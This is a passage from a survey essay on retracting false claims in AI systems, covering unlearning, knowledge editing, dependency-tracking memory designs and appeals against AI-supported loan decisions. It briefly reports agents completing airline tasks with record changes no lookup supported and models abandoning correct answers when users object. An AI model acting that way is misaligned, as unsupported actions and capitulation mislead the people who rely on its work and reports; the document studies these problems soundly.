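A run can end with the correct answer even though the false claim remains. A later search may return the correct fact, and the agent may use it without comparing it with the corrupted one. The model may also have learned the answer in training. This is quite likely here because the questions draw on Wikipedia and every run started from one that had succeeded.

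The answer can also be right by coincidence despite the false claim. Feng and colleagues noticed models that reasoned about the wrong person, such as a former president, and still gave the right birthplace because both people's spouses were born there. With the facts supplied, GPT-4.1 mini answered 93.7% of the questions about the world correctly, but only 70.8% both correctly and with reasoning that included every required fact. Nearly a quarter of its correct answers therefore came with written reasoning that left out at least one required fact.

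Suppose the true price in the memo example is 44 euros per part, but a faulty lookup returns 40. An order of 1,000 parts fits the 45,000 euro budget at either price, so a test that checks only this conclusion counts the run as a success. The manager then raises the order to 1,100 parts. If the assistant still relies on the 40 euro price, it calculates 44,000 euros and approves an order that actually costs 48,400.

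To find out whether an agent has dropped a claim, a tester would have to ask about the claim directly after the run, then ask a different question whose answer depends on it. *STALE*'s three questions come close to this, and its results show how far the answers can diverge. An agent that passes both checks still hasn't retracted the claim if it doesn't notify the people who saw it.

The same gap exists when agents take actions. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes tests in a simulated airline service in which the agent needs to look up information before changing a record, but the lookup fails. The agent could still finish the task while making a change that no successful lookup supported. An auditor would not see this in a log that records only completed bookings.

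Accurate tool results after the corruption probably also make recovery look easier than it is. *ToolGate* (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images, and checked its answer immediately after each tool call. When the agent had been right and the tool was wrong, it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Teaching agents to ignore their tools wouldn't solve this. According to *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025), accepting outside evidence can improve a model's weak answers but also overwrite its strong and correct ones. Similarly, a model that readily accepts users' objections may correct some errors but also give up some correct answers.

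### Removing a retracted claim from the weights

Models also learn claims from scientific papers that journals later retract, and a user's message can't change what they have learned. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove specific information from a model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether unlearning removes a claim or only the model's answers to particular questions about it.

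One of their three datasets contains 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim, in formats such as multiple choice and true or false, and divided the questions into two sets. They then trained models to forget the answers to one set and tested the models on both sets. A model that had lost the claim itself should do badly on both.

The table shows two of the methods they tried. *Gradient difference* pushes the model away from the answers it should forget while training it on those it should keep. *Negative preference optimisation* treats the answers to forget as ones people have rejected, and the version here also trains the model on the answers to keep.

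| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 88% | 85% | 59% |
| Gradient difference | 45% | 78% | 59% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 63% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 68% | 75% | 65% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 33% | 13% | 51% |

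In three of the four attempts, the models forgot many of the answers they had trained on but could still answer most of the other questions about the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns instead of removing the claim. In the fourth attempt, which used Llama 3 with negative preference optimisation, forgetting did spread to the other questions, but the model also lost 14 points on the general knowledge test, and its score on claims from other papers, which it should have kept, fell from 84% to 66%.

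Forgetting also spread when OLMo trained on the second set with gradient difference. Its score fell from 88% to 55% on the first set and from 87% to 68% on the claims it should have kept. So where the methods caused forgetting beyond the training questions, they also caused forgetting of claims that should have been kept.

These questions all concern the retracted claim itself, not claims that depend on it, so the study doesn't show whether the models would drop those too. It would be surprising if they did so reliably, since even a rephrased question often brings the original claim back. Both models are small, and companies' largest models might behave differently.

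Even perfect unlearning would be closer to deletion than to retraction, because a reader who cited the unlearned paper could get no warning from the model that the journal had withdrawn it.

### Ripple effects of an edit

*Knowledge editing* changes a fact in a model's weights instead of removing it. Researchers call the further changes that should follow *ripple effects*. If an edit makes Keir Starmer the Prime Minister, the model should also change its answer about the Prime Minister's spouse, but not its answer about Rishi Sunak's birthplace. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) was an early study of whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs it entails, and whether it leaves unrelated beliefs alone.

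*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that it can be hard to say exactly what should follow from even one simple new fact, so there may be no agreed list of answers to test an edited model against. It also questions whether language models have coherent beliefs that anyone could revise.

TRACK avoids part of this difficulty because its questions are chains of known facts with a definite answer. Besides putting the new facts in the prompt, Feng and colleagues tried to get them into the weights by fine-tuning. For Qwen3 8B on the questions about the world, the pass rates were:

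| How the model got the new facts | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.4% |
| In the prompt | 77.7% |

Fine-tuning on a question's own missing facts made almost no difference. When the team trained the same model on the facts for all 500 questions together, its pass rate fell to 4.1%, and the pass rate of a smaller version, Qwen3 4B, fell to zero.

These pass rates don't distinguish a model that never absorbed a fact from one that absorbed it but couldn't reason from it. They also cover only ordinary fine-tuning of models with at most 11 billion parameters, not the more targeted methods that change selected weights. Within those limits, a company that finds a false fact in its model would do better to put the correction in the prompt than to fine-tune on it. The benefit still depends on the model, since Llama 3.2 11B hardly gained from having the facts in its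 prompt.

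## Systems that record what each claim rests on

A model that rereads the memo has to work out how the memo's claims depend on each other each time. Developers can instead store these dependencies outside the model and let ordinary software trace them, as truth maintenance systems did. The model then only has to identify the claims in the text and what each one rests on.

### Eight operations and a record

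In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier of this kind for long conversations. A language model called the Interpreter reads each message and sorts its content into one or more of eight operations. A *symbolic engine*, a conventional program with fixed rules, then applies those operations to the record. The examples here come from the purchasing memo.

| Operation | Example | Main effect on the record |
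|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The list says 40 euros" | Adds a claim that rests on no other claim |
| Hypothesise | "Then 1,000 units would cost 40,000 euros" | Adds a claim with links to the claims it rests on |
| Support | "Last week's quote says the same" | Links more evidence to an existing claim |
| Undermine | "But the list has no date" | Weakens a claim and stores the reason |
| Revise | "That list is void" | Marks a claim as abandoned |
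| Expand awareness | "There might be a delivery charge" | Adds a possibility nobody had considered |
| Resolve | "Agreed, we order 1,000" | Marks a claim as settled |
| Question | "Why is it so cheap?" | Stores an open question |

Abandoned claims stay in the record, which also shows who committed to what. In a scenario the researchers wrote, a product lead chooses a software library over an engineer's objection. Her decision rests on three recorded assumptions, including that a plan to support long-running documents is unconfirmed. When the company later confirms the plan, the engine flags the decision for review and leaves unrelated conclusions unchanged. The engineer's objection is still in the record, so the team can start its review there.

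### Which claims a retraction reaches

Let *Dep(a)* be the set of claims that the record lists as support for claim *a*. If someone withdraws claim *b*, the engine builds the *affected set* in rounds:

*X₀* = every claim *a* with *b* in *Dep(a)*

*Xₖ₊₁* = *Xₖ* plus every claim that has a member of *Xₖ* in its *Dep*

The engine stops when a round adds nothing. For the price list, *X₀* contains the unit price and the delivery date. The next three rounds add the total, the budget conclusion and the recommendation. The engine follows each link at most once, so its running time grows at worst linearly with the size of the record. In simulated conversations of up to 2,000 turns, a query took less than half a microsecond and needed no language model.

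He, Hu and colleagues prove that the affected set contains exactly the claims connected to the withdrawn one by a path of recorded links. The guarantee covers only recorded links. If the Interpreter never linked the total to the unit price, withdrawing the unit price leaves the total in place, and the engine reports no error.

The engine also checks each statement the model is about to make. It finds the statement's record, follows the links to everything that supports it, and accepts the statement only if every claim it rests on still stands. This assumes that someone has matched the statement to the right record.

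Neither procedure considers whether a claim has other support. The affected set for the price list includes the June delivery date, even though the signed email also supports that date. The check on new statements requires every recorded support to stand, so if the email is added as a second source, the date fails the check when either source no longer stands. This strictness suits a system that only asks a person to review the claim again.

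### Structured updates and raw text

The team tested the verifier on two sets of questions about changing facts. Each ReviseQA problem starts with a logical conclusion and its premises. The premises are then edited seven times, and the system must work out what follows after each edit. FactConsolidation contains a long stream of numbered facts, 35% to 40% of which are later replaced. Its questions are about the current values, and answering them takes either one fact or a chain of facts. The table compares the verifier with ordinary search over the same text.

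| Share of right answers | GPT-4o, search | GPT-4o, verifier | Qwen2.5 7B, search | Qwen2.5 7B, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits both right | 51% | 63% | 36% | 54% |
| ReviseQA, all seven right | 24% | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| Current value, one fact | 95% | 98% | 46% | 98% |
| Current value, chain of facts | 13% | 74% | 4% | 64% |

In these runs the engine received structured updates, so it didn't depend on a model to interpret the text. When GPT-4o produced every update from raw text, the ReviseQA scores in the table's first two rows changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. On the two shorter FactConsolidation streams, the scores of three smaller models changed by at most 1.5 points. GPT-4o detected 4,355 of the 4,361 ReviseQA edits that removed a premise the conclusion rested on.

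These results are strong, but they mostly show that a model can tell which fact replaces which. Recognising that a new capital city replaces an old one is easier than recognising that a recommendation rests on a price. In the test of tracing itself, the researchers gave the engine the correct links for 64 scenarios from investigation files. The engine found the whole affected set in 13 scenarios when it followed the links one step, and in all 64 when it followed them to the end.

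GPT-4o also found all 64 sets when it received only the relevant chain of links, and 61 when the chain was in a 51,000-token file. So a model can follow dependencies well once someone has written them down. The engine does it faster, at almost no cost, and with the same result every time.

The gains were smaller on BEAM, a set of long open-ended conversations. The verifier, working from raw text, scored 0.249 out of 1 on questions where some of the evidence had been revised during the conversation, compared with 0.202 for search. The two scored equally on questions where none of the evidence had been revised.

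### Four states instead of deletion

An assistant's long-term memory has a further problem, because an outdated memory may still be the right answer to a question about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, therefore give each stored memory one of four states:

- *active*, for memories the assistant can use as current;
- *needs verification*, for those that rest on something that has changed;
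- *historical only*, for those it should keep mainly for questions about the past;
- *superseded*, for those that newer evidence has directly replaced.

A language model selects which memories new evidence replaces, and the software marks them as superseded. The software then follows typed links from those memories and updates the ones it reaches. A memory reached by a "supports" link becomes "needs verification", and one reached by a "used by" link becomes "historical only". If several paths reach the same memory, it takes whichever state is furthest down the software's list of states.

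In the paper's example, an assistant chooses Hotel X for a trip, then receives information that the hotel is sold out on 10 January. The system marks the outdated memory as superseded, the claim built on it as needing verification, and the decision that used the claim as historical. A similar hotel memory that doesn't depend on the outdated one stays active.

The software never changes the text of a memory. It uses each memory's state to rank it in search results, and favours old records when the question is about the past. Before the assistant answers, a separate *premise check* looks for outdated facts that the question assumes. If it finds one, it gives the model both the old fact and the current one.

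### What the cascade added

A system can make two opposite mistakes when it spreads a retraction. *Over-invalidation* is no longer treating a claim as current when it should stand, such as withdrawing the factory's location along with the price list. *Under-invalidation* is leaving a claim in place when it should fall, such as the total of 40,000 euros. Wang, Liu and colleagues measure each as the share of cases with at least one such mistake.

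The researchers wrote 100 cases to test PACMI, each with six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions. One question asked about the current state, one assumed the old fact was still true, and one asked about the past. The table compares PACMI with versions of it that each lack one part and with two rival designs.

| System | Right answers out of 300 |
|---|---|
| PACMI | 297 (99%) |
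| PACMI without the cascade to dependent memories | 289 (96%) |
| Best rival, which links related notes | 271 (90%) |
| PACMI without the premise check | 250 (83%) |
| PACMI without special treatment of old records | 230 (77%) |
| A model that overwrites old memories | 189 (63%) |

PACMI's lead over the best rival is too large to be chance, but it is little evidence that dependency records help. Removing the cascade raised the number of errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Removing the premise check added far more errors and put PACMI behind its rival. The premise check requires identifying which fact the new evidence replaced, but not what else rested on that fact.

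Part of the explanation is that the cases were small. With six memories and room for five in the prompt, the new evidence was nearly always included, and the model could work out the consequences itself. The questions in the published examples are also mostly about the replaced fact, such as the user's home city, and less about what followed from it. The cascade might help more with a larger memory and questions about distant consequences, but the experiment doesn't show that.

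The benchmark's annotators also supplied the links between memories, which the competing systems didn't receive. Every memory downstream of a replaced one was supposed to be invalidated, so no case contained a claim with a second source. PACMI's over-invalidation of zero is therefore no evidence that it would keep a delivery date that a signed email also supports. As designed, it would mark that date as needing verification, which is reasonable, but it would also give the same mark to the total, which has no support left.

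Overwriting a memory is in effect a silent correction that can erase the earlier fact. The model that rewrote its memories correctly answered only 42 of the 100 questions about the past. In one case, it changed a user's profession from accountant to data scientist and could no longer identify the earlier profession.

### Looking for other support before withdrawing a claim

StateGraph, from a team with the same lead author, finds the links itself and checks for a second source. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, describe four steps:

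1. The software collects pairs of claims that might be connected. It looks for cues such as a shared task, a tool that used one claim to produce the other, or words like "because" and "so we can".
2. A language model decides which claim in each pair would rest on the other, and in what way.
3. The model considers whether the second claim would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If the second claim would fail, the link is *strict*. If it would lose some support without clearly failing, the link is *weak*. If nothing would change, the software drops the link.
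4. When a claim later falls, the software follows the links. Before it withdraws a dependent claim, it looks for current, independent support elsewhere, and it doesn't count circular support.

The third step distinguishes dependence from similarity. Two claims about the same supplier may be independent, and a production schedule may depend on a delivery date even if the two claims have no words in common.

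Suppose the supplier replaces the price list with one that says 50 euros and gives no delivery date, and that each system has the right links for the memo. By their published rules, the three systems would then treat the six claims like this:

| Claim | Verifier | PACMI | StateGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit price is 40 euros | Affected | Needs verification | Stale |
| 1,000 units cost 40,000 euros | Affected | Needs verification | Needs recomputing |
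| The cost fits the budget | Affected | Needs verification | Needs recomputing |
| We should place the order | Affected | Historical only | Needs recomputing |
| Delivery by June is possible | Affected | Needs verification | Current |
| The factory is in Linz | Not affected | Active | Current |

StateGraph comes closest to the rule that a claim should be dropped only when no support is left, but it would keep the June date with no note that one of the date's two sources was gone. It would also wrongly keep the date if nobody had recorded that the clerk copied it from the list.

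To test the system, the team wrote 50 cases in which a change affects claims up to three or more steps away. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system withdraws most of the dependent claims that should fall and few others. StateGraph scored 79.5, and the best existing memory system scored 64.3. The gap was about 7 points for claims one step from the change and 26 points for those at least three steps away. Removing one part at a time gave these results:

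| Version of StateGraph | F1 | Over-invalidation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5 | 5.2% |
| Without the search for other support | 68.2 | 21.0% |
| Without the "would it still hold?" step | 65.9 | 19.0% |
| Marking every dependent claim it reaches as stale | 62.8 | 25.0% |
| Without the cascade | 45.6 | 7.0% |

These figures are the best evidence here for checking whether a claim has other support before invalidating it, since over-invalidation roughly quadrupled without that check. They also show a much larger benefit from the cascade than PACMI's experiment did. StateGraph's score counts the status of every dependent claim, whereas PACMI's counts answers, which a model can get right without having the right status for each claim.

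The evidence is still limited. The team wrote the cases itself, with only 10 to 15 at each distance, and ran no significance tests. It also reports that it no longer has a record of how many times it ran each version.

### Noticing a change and getting the new value right

Withdrawing the total of 40,000 euros prevents one mistake, but the manager still needs a correct total. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates *detection*, which is noticing that something a stored claim rests on has changed, from *repair*, which is producing the right new value.

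Let *m* be the share of changed claims that a system fails to notice, *r* the share of noticed ones that it repairs correctly, and *a* the share of unnoticed ones for which it gives the right answer anyway. Its accuracy on changed claims is then

(1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

Suppose a system detects 90% of changes, correctly repairs 20% of those, and gets 5% of the changes it misses right by luck. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 18.5%. Perfect detection would raise that to only 20%, while correctly repairing 95% of the detected changes would raise it to 86%.

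MemShift applies this to an invented person's e-mails, calendar and other records over twelve months. Some of the stored claims depend on the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" might mean everyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings within a certain number of days. The test can change a record, delete a record, or change a definition while leaving the records the same.

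The researchers built their own memory system so they could switch tracking on and off and choose the repair method. The table shows the system's accuracy with the small model Qwen3.5 9B on changed claims after the person redefined some terms.

| | The model works out the new value | Fixed rules compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Without tracking changes | 26.9% | 64.7% |
| Tracking changes | 27.1% | 91.6% |

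Tracking changes added 27 points when fixed rules made the repairs, but almost nothing when the model made them. The fixed-rule result is an upper limit, because the same rules produced the answer key for nearly all the claims.

The models were weak on claims that summarise many records under a definition. The four open models each repaired at most a quarter of these correctly, while the fixed rules repaired at least 91%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired 50% when it saw a selection of the records and 92% when it saw all of them. Having the small model write a program for each definition, then running it on the records, also recovered much of the loss. The memo's total is easy to repair because software can store the multiplication and rerun it with the new price.

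Tracking can be too broad or too narrow. One version reopened a claim whenever anything arrived in the mailbox or calendar the claim came from. It missed almost no changes, but it reopened at least 99% of the claims that hadn't changed. Another tracked only the groups of records, such as message threads, that contained something the model had cited for the claim. It missed 17% of the changed claims after records changed and 32% after a redefinition, mostly because a new record that the model couldn't have cited earlier had become relevant.

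Ordinary citations have the same gap, since an unexpected delivery charge doesn't change any of the sources cited for the memo's total. To catch such changes, the system also has to store a rule for what the total should include, such as "all charges from this supplier for this order".

### Getting the links from ordinary text

All these systems depend on correct links, and the strongest results come from tests in which someone supplied them. PACMI's annotators provided the links, and He, Hu and colleagues used files that contained them for tracing.

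StateGraph measures most directly how well software finds links by itself. Its first step found 62.5% of the true links in the 50 cases. The later steps can only discard links, so the final record lacked at least 37.5% of the true ones. The final set of links had an F1 of 61.7 because it missed some true links and included some wrong ones.

In the memo, four links connect the price list to the recommendation. If software had a 62.5% chance of finding each link, independently of the others, it would find all four only about 15% of the time. StateGraph withdrew distant claims much more reliably than that. Wang, Zhao and colleagues explain that a missing link lowers the score only if it changes a claim's status, which it often doesn't when the claim should stand anyway. The missing links in a company's own documents may not be as harmless.

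People also find links hard to judge. When two annotators labelled some of StateGraph's cases, they agreed only moderately on the type of dependency (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and better on which claims should still stand (0.79). The team didn't record how many cases both annotators had labelled, so these figures are rough.

The verifier's Interpreter had similar trouble with natural conversation. In a scripted discussion between three engineers about a system failure, the best model identified every operation correctly in 63% of the messages. On the four turns where the engineers' view of the problem shifted most, no model scored above 50%. Mistakes on these turns do the most damage because this is where the engineers revise or abandon earlier claims.

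StateGraph uses one language model to classify the links, test them and look for other support. An error in the first step may therefore recur in the later ones, and the researchers leave independent checking as an open problem. A company could reduce this risk by recording links as claims are made. Software that multiplies a price by a quantity, for example, can record exactly which two figures it used. The basis for a recommendation in prose can't be traced as exactly, so someone who contests it should be able to see the recorded links and add a missing one.

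Missing links also make an empty result ambiguous. If an auditor withdraws a source and the software finds no dependent claims, there may be none, or the links to them may never have been recorded. The interface should at least distinguish a claim that rests on nothing else from one whose support nobody has recorded.

### Actions already taken

A dependency record can include actions as well as claims. In StateGraph's main example, an assistant believes a user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a review at 3 p.m. is possible, and plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The software follows the links from the user's availability to the pending action, blocks it and returns the plan for revision. Wang, Zhao and colleagues omit their results on action decisions because the surviving records were too incomplete to reconstruct those results, so it is unclear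 how well this works.

Blocking works only before the action happens. If the assistant has already ordered the 1,000 parts, marking the recommendation as stale doesn't cancel the order. Cancelling it takes a second action, which may cost money or need the supplier's consent. The record would have to show which claims the order relied on, whether anyone can still cancel it, until when and at what price.

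Even then, the software shouldn't cancel the order automatically. Suppose cancelling costs 400 euros. If the new price is 44 euros, which still fits the budget, cancelling might waste the fee, but at 50 euros it is probably right. The new price can't be inferred from the withdrawal of the old list, so the retraction should prompt someone who knows the new price to review the order.

Mistaken retractions are another reason for caution. Models often abandon correct answers when a user objects, and software that follows the dependency record then withdraws every claim that rests on those answers. It can restore the claims quickly once someone notices the mistake, but if it has also cancelled an order for parts, the supplier may have sold them to another buyer.

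While a claim is disputed, the assistant can delay actions that rely on it, which is easy to reverse. It should cancel completed actions only after someone has confirmed the retraction, unless the deadline for cancelling comes first.

### Copies elsewhere

Copies raise a similar problem, because correcting the assistant's record doesn't change text already copied from it. MemShift tested this by moving a memory to a second product. When the export included the tracking data for each claim, the second product detected later changes as well as the original did, but without that data it detected none.

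Tracking data helps only if the new product also has access to the sources. A colleague's spreadsheet with "40 euros" typed into a cell has neither. The company has to tell the people who have such copies about the retraction, or the retraction won't meet Caponetto's condition of reaching its audience.

Software could find many of those people with the same procedure that finds dependent claims. Each time someone receives the memo, the software would add an entry to the record with the recipient's name, the date and links to the claims in that version. The affected set for the price list would then include those entries along with the claims. A recipient who got the whole memo on Monday would learn that the price and three conclusions no longer had support and that the delivery date had lost one of its two sources, while someone who got only the factory's address would receive no notice.

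The notice should name the withdrawn claims and state whether a replacement exists, since "the memo has been updated" leaves the reader to search for what changed. It should also go to other software that used the memo, such as an ordering system, in a form the software can act on. The verifier already produces short messages like this inside a conversation, listing the decision that is no longer supported and the assumption that failed.

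Such a list includes only the recipients the company knows about. If the manager forwards the memo privately, the new reader won't be on it. A link in each copy to a page showing the current status of its claims would let anyone who later doubts the figure look it up. This helps only readers who think to check, so the company still has to contact known recipients directly.

Deleting the source doesn't solve the problem either, because a person may get a false record deleted while the conclusions drawn from it stay in use. In the MemShift benchmark, a memory that only added new entries handled 9% of the changed claims correctly after deletions, often because it kept answering from records that no longer existed. Tracking changes raised that to 58%. The benchmark also let a person revoke an agent's permission to use their data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that, of the memories they measured,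 all those that stored derived claims still leaked information afterwards.

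## Appeals against AI-supported decisions

A person who thinks they were wrongly refused a loan has to persuade the lender to reconsider. The formal way to do this is an *appeal*, a request for review by someone with the power to change the decision.

The invented applicant discussed earlier was refused a loan after her file recorded only half her salary. The lender's model gave her a 60% chance of repaying, below the 80% threshold, but would have given her 90% with her true salary. To get the refusal reversed, she has to find out that software scored her, learn why it scored her badly, file an appeal, and reach a reviewer who can see her file. The reviewer needs a standard for deciding whether the refusal was wrong, and a way to correct it for her and for anyone else affected by the same error.

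### Notice, reasons and filing

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which presents recommendations from a workshop of US officials, technologists and lawyers, treats notice as a precondition for everything else. It calls for agencies to tell the public about an automated system before adopting it, and to give each affected person a notice that they can understand and act on.

Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots and virtual assistants in the EU have had to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). That rule helps an applicant who chats with a lender's assistant, but not one whose form goes to a scoring model she never interacts with.

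The applicant also needs reasons specific enough to check. "You did not meet our lending criteria" gives her nothing to dispute, while "your recorded monthly income is 1,500 euros" shows her the mistake. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes letters that connect the facts of a case to a published list of factors and explain how the decision-maker weighed them. It also proposes simple filing, help for the people affected, and a rule that silence from the reviewer doesn't count as a refusal.

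### What the reviewer can see and consider

A reviewer who receives only the score of 60% can do little except agree with it. Running the model again on the same file would give the same result, because the file still contains only half the salary. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* therefore says the record reviewers see should include material about the model if the reasons depend on it. Lawfare adds that government contractors shouldn't be able to block an appeal by claiming trade secrets.

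The reviewer must also be free to consider facts the software did not use. In Lawfare's example, a disability benefit depends by law on "medical necessity". An applicant should be able to show this through factors other than those in the automated process, because otherwise the software's factors in effect replace the legal test.

### Starting a review and reversing a decision

Huang and Grote distinguish a *triggering standard*, which evidence must meet to start a review, from an *overturn standard*, which it must meet to reverse the decision. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error. The amount of proof each standard requires depends on the law and customs of the field.

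A payslip showing twice the recorded income should be enough to get a refused loan applicant a review. To reverse the refusal, the lender would have to confirm that the payslip is genuine and that the corrected income puts her above the threshold. If the lender demanded that much proof before agreeing to a review, she would need to know the model's threshold and her other recorded data to get one.

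### Why explanations rarely show that a decision was wrong

Lenders and employers can explain a model's decision with a counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income", or with two other standard methods. *LIME* estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the model's prediction for people similar to the applicant. *Anchors* finds conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision for such people, for example "changed jobs within the past six months".

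Freiesleben and colleagues argue that these methods help little in showing that a decision was wrong. Their argument builds on their two senses of a correct decision. The normatively correct decision is *y*, whether the applicant would in fact repay. The epistemically correct one, *d(x)*, follows the lender's rule with her true data *x* and the true probability *p(x)*. The lender's actual decision, *d̂(x̃)*, uses an estimated probability *p̂* and the recorded data *x̃*. The decision is then:

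- *normatively contestable* if *d̂(x̃)* ≠ *y*;
- *epistemically contestable* if *d̂(x̃)* ≠ *d(x)*;
- *somewhere contestable* if *d̂(z)* ≠ *d(z)* for at least one set of data *z* within a small distance of *x̃*.

They also call a model *somewhere inaccurate* if *p̂(z)* ≠ *p(z)* for at least one such *z*. The first two definitions concern the applicant's own decision, but the other two concern someone like her, who may not exist.

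An explanation can suggest an error to an applicant only if it conflicts with something she already believes about how lending should work. If a counterfactual shows that 10 euros more income would have got her the loan, she may reasonably think that she and an otherwise identical applicant earning 10 euros more should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the other applicant's approval.

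LIME proves even less. If it shows that a higher income lowered the model's prediction, the model is probably wrong about something. But it might have estimated 30% where the true figure was 50%, and the decision would be the same because both are below the 80% threshold. With Anchors, the applicant might believe that a salary like hers is reason enough to lend, while the explanation shows that the model refuses nearly everyone who has recently changed jobs. If she is right and enough similar people meet both conditions, the model must be wrong about at least one of those people, but Freiesleben and colleagues' proof shows that it need not be wrong about her.

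All three results depend on the applicant's belief being correct, and it may not be. A lender can properly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

### Evidence that could reverse the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can, by the lender's own standards, justify reversing a decision. The simplest is an error in the applicant's file. Applicants should see their recorded data and be able to test a limited number of alternative inputs (*what-if access*). If an applicant proves her true salary and the model then approves her, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model.

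Another ground for appeal is *overruling evidence*, meaning relevant facts the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible predictions, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. In practice, a lender has no model that can account for whatever evidence an applicant brings, so the applicant has to argue that it matters and the two sides negotiate.

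The third is *predictive multiplicity*, which occurs when equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same process, with equally good results, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If approval is correct, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30% are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

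chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This is a good reason to review her case, but it seems too weak to justify reversing the decision on its own, since most of the models still produce a refusal. If the models were evenly split, the lender would have no basis in them for preferring one answer, and a person should probably decide.

### The case for counterfactual explanations

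Counterfactuals are more useful when the complaint is that the lender or employer used a forbidden reason. If a rejected applicant is told "you would have been offered an interview if you had been white", the statement is about the decision in her case, and it matters regardless of whether the model predicted her performance accurately. Freiesleben and colleagues' proofs don't cover such ethical grounds, so they don't count against this use.

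Huang and Grote defend counterfactual explanations because they are easy to generate, easy for laypeople to understand, and available without inspecting the model's internals. Their main example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. His case relied on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test result. This wasn't enough on its own, because he also had to link the result to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work. He had job reports that helped with this, but another applicant might not.

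The right counterfactual is hard to get. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Someone checking for discrimination therefore has to try every combination of forbidden features. Two features require three checks and ten require 1,023, even if each feature has only one alternative. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can pick a harmless one, such as "you would have got the job with a PhD".

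Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find clerical errors. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the mistake, but one about her savings would not, so it is easier to show her the file.

They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with a case worker to suggest useful ones. The limit is necessary because many queries could reveal other people's data or let someone copy the model. This is close to Freiesleben and colleagues' what-if access, so the two papers disagree more about what one ready-made explanation can achieve than about what to provide. Neither paper tests its proposal on real appeals, and case workers would cost far more than automatic explanations.

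Together, the two papers suggest roughly this division:

| Evidence | Enough to start a review? | Enough to reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation that conflicts with common sense | Sometimes | No |
| A counterfactual showing that a forbidden feature changed the result | Yes | Sometimes, depending on the law |
| Equally good models that disagree about the person | Yes | Rarely, unless they split about evenly |
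| A wrong entry whose correction changes the result | Yes | Yes |
| Relevant facts that the model never considered | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer finds them strong enough |

### What practitioners want explanations to do

For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design, recruited from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision. They also discussed a fictional welfare claimant whom a French benefits agency's algorithm had flagged for possible fraud.

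Based on the interviews, the researchers distinguish a *descriptive* explanation, which covers how a system reached its result, from a *normative* one, which justifies using the system and its rules. They consider justification essential because a description of a decision doesn't show that it was legitimate. Someone who thinks a threshold of 80% is too strict does need a justification, but the applicant whose salary was wrong needs only a description that includes the salary figure.

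The experts also thought that giving good reasons for decisions could prevent pointless appeals, because people could see when an unwelcome decision was acceptable. But one predicted that institutions that explained themselves properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". The interviews don't show which effect is larger, because they record expectations rather than what happened to appeals.

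Some of the experts had never encountered research on "contestability", and one preferred the word "redress". Lawyers tend to think first of courts, while designers think of mediation, ombudspersons and requests for human review. Several experts doubted that any of these would help if a system existed mainly to impose sanctions or singled out vulnerable groups from the start.

### Remedies and similar cases

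Correcting the applicant's salary and running the model again should get her the loan. If she has meanwhile borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, she has also lost money, so *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* includes measures to make people whole among the possible remedies. It also recommends that the reviewer's letter explain the new outcome in terms of the same published factors as the original refusal.

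Suppose the lender's software halved the income of everyone paid every two weeks. An appeal would correct one applicant's file, but people who were refused and didn't appeal would stay refused. The experts in Schmude and colleagues' study similarly said that individual appeals serve individual interests and rarely change a system. They saw more potential in collective action, but thought EU law had not explored it enough.

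A lender with a good dependency record could find every decision that relied on the faulty income figures and reopen it without waiting for a complaint. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed, along with regular reviews of recurring problems. The share of appeals that succeed can't show whether a lender has done any of this.

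### Rights to contest in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the applicant her strongest rights. Under Article 16, she can have inaccurate personal data corrected, and Article 19 generally requires the lender to report the correction to anyone to whom it disclosed the data. Neither article obliges the lender to reconsider the loan.

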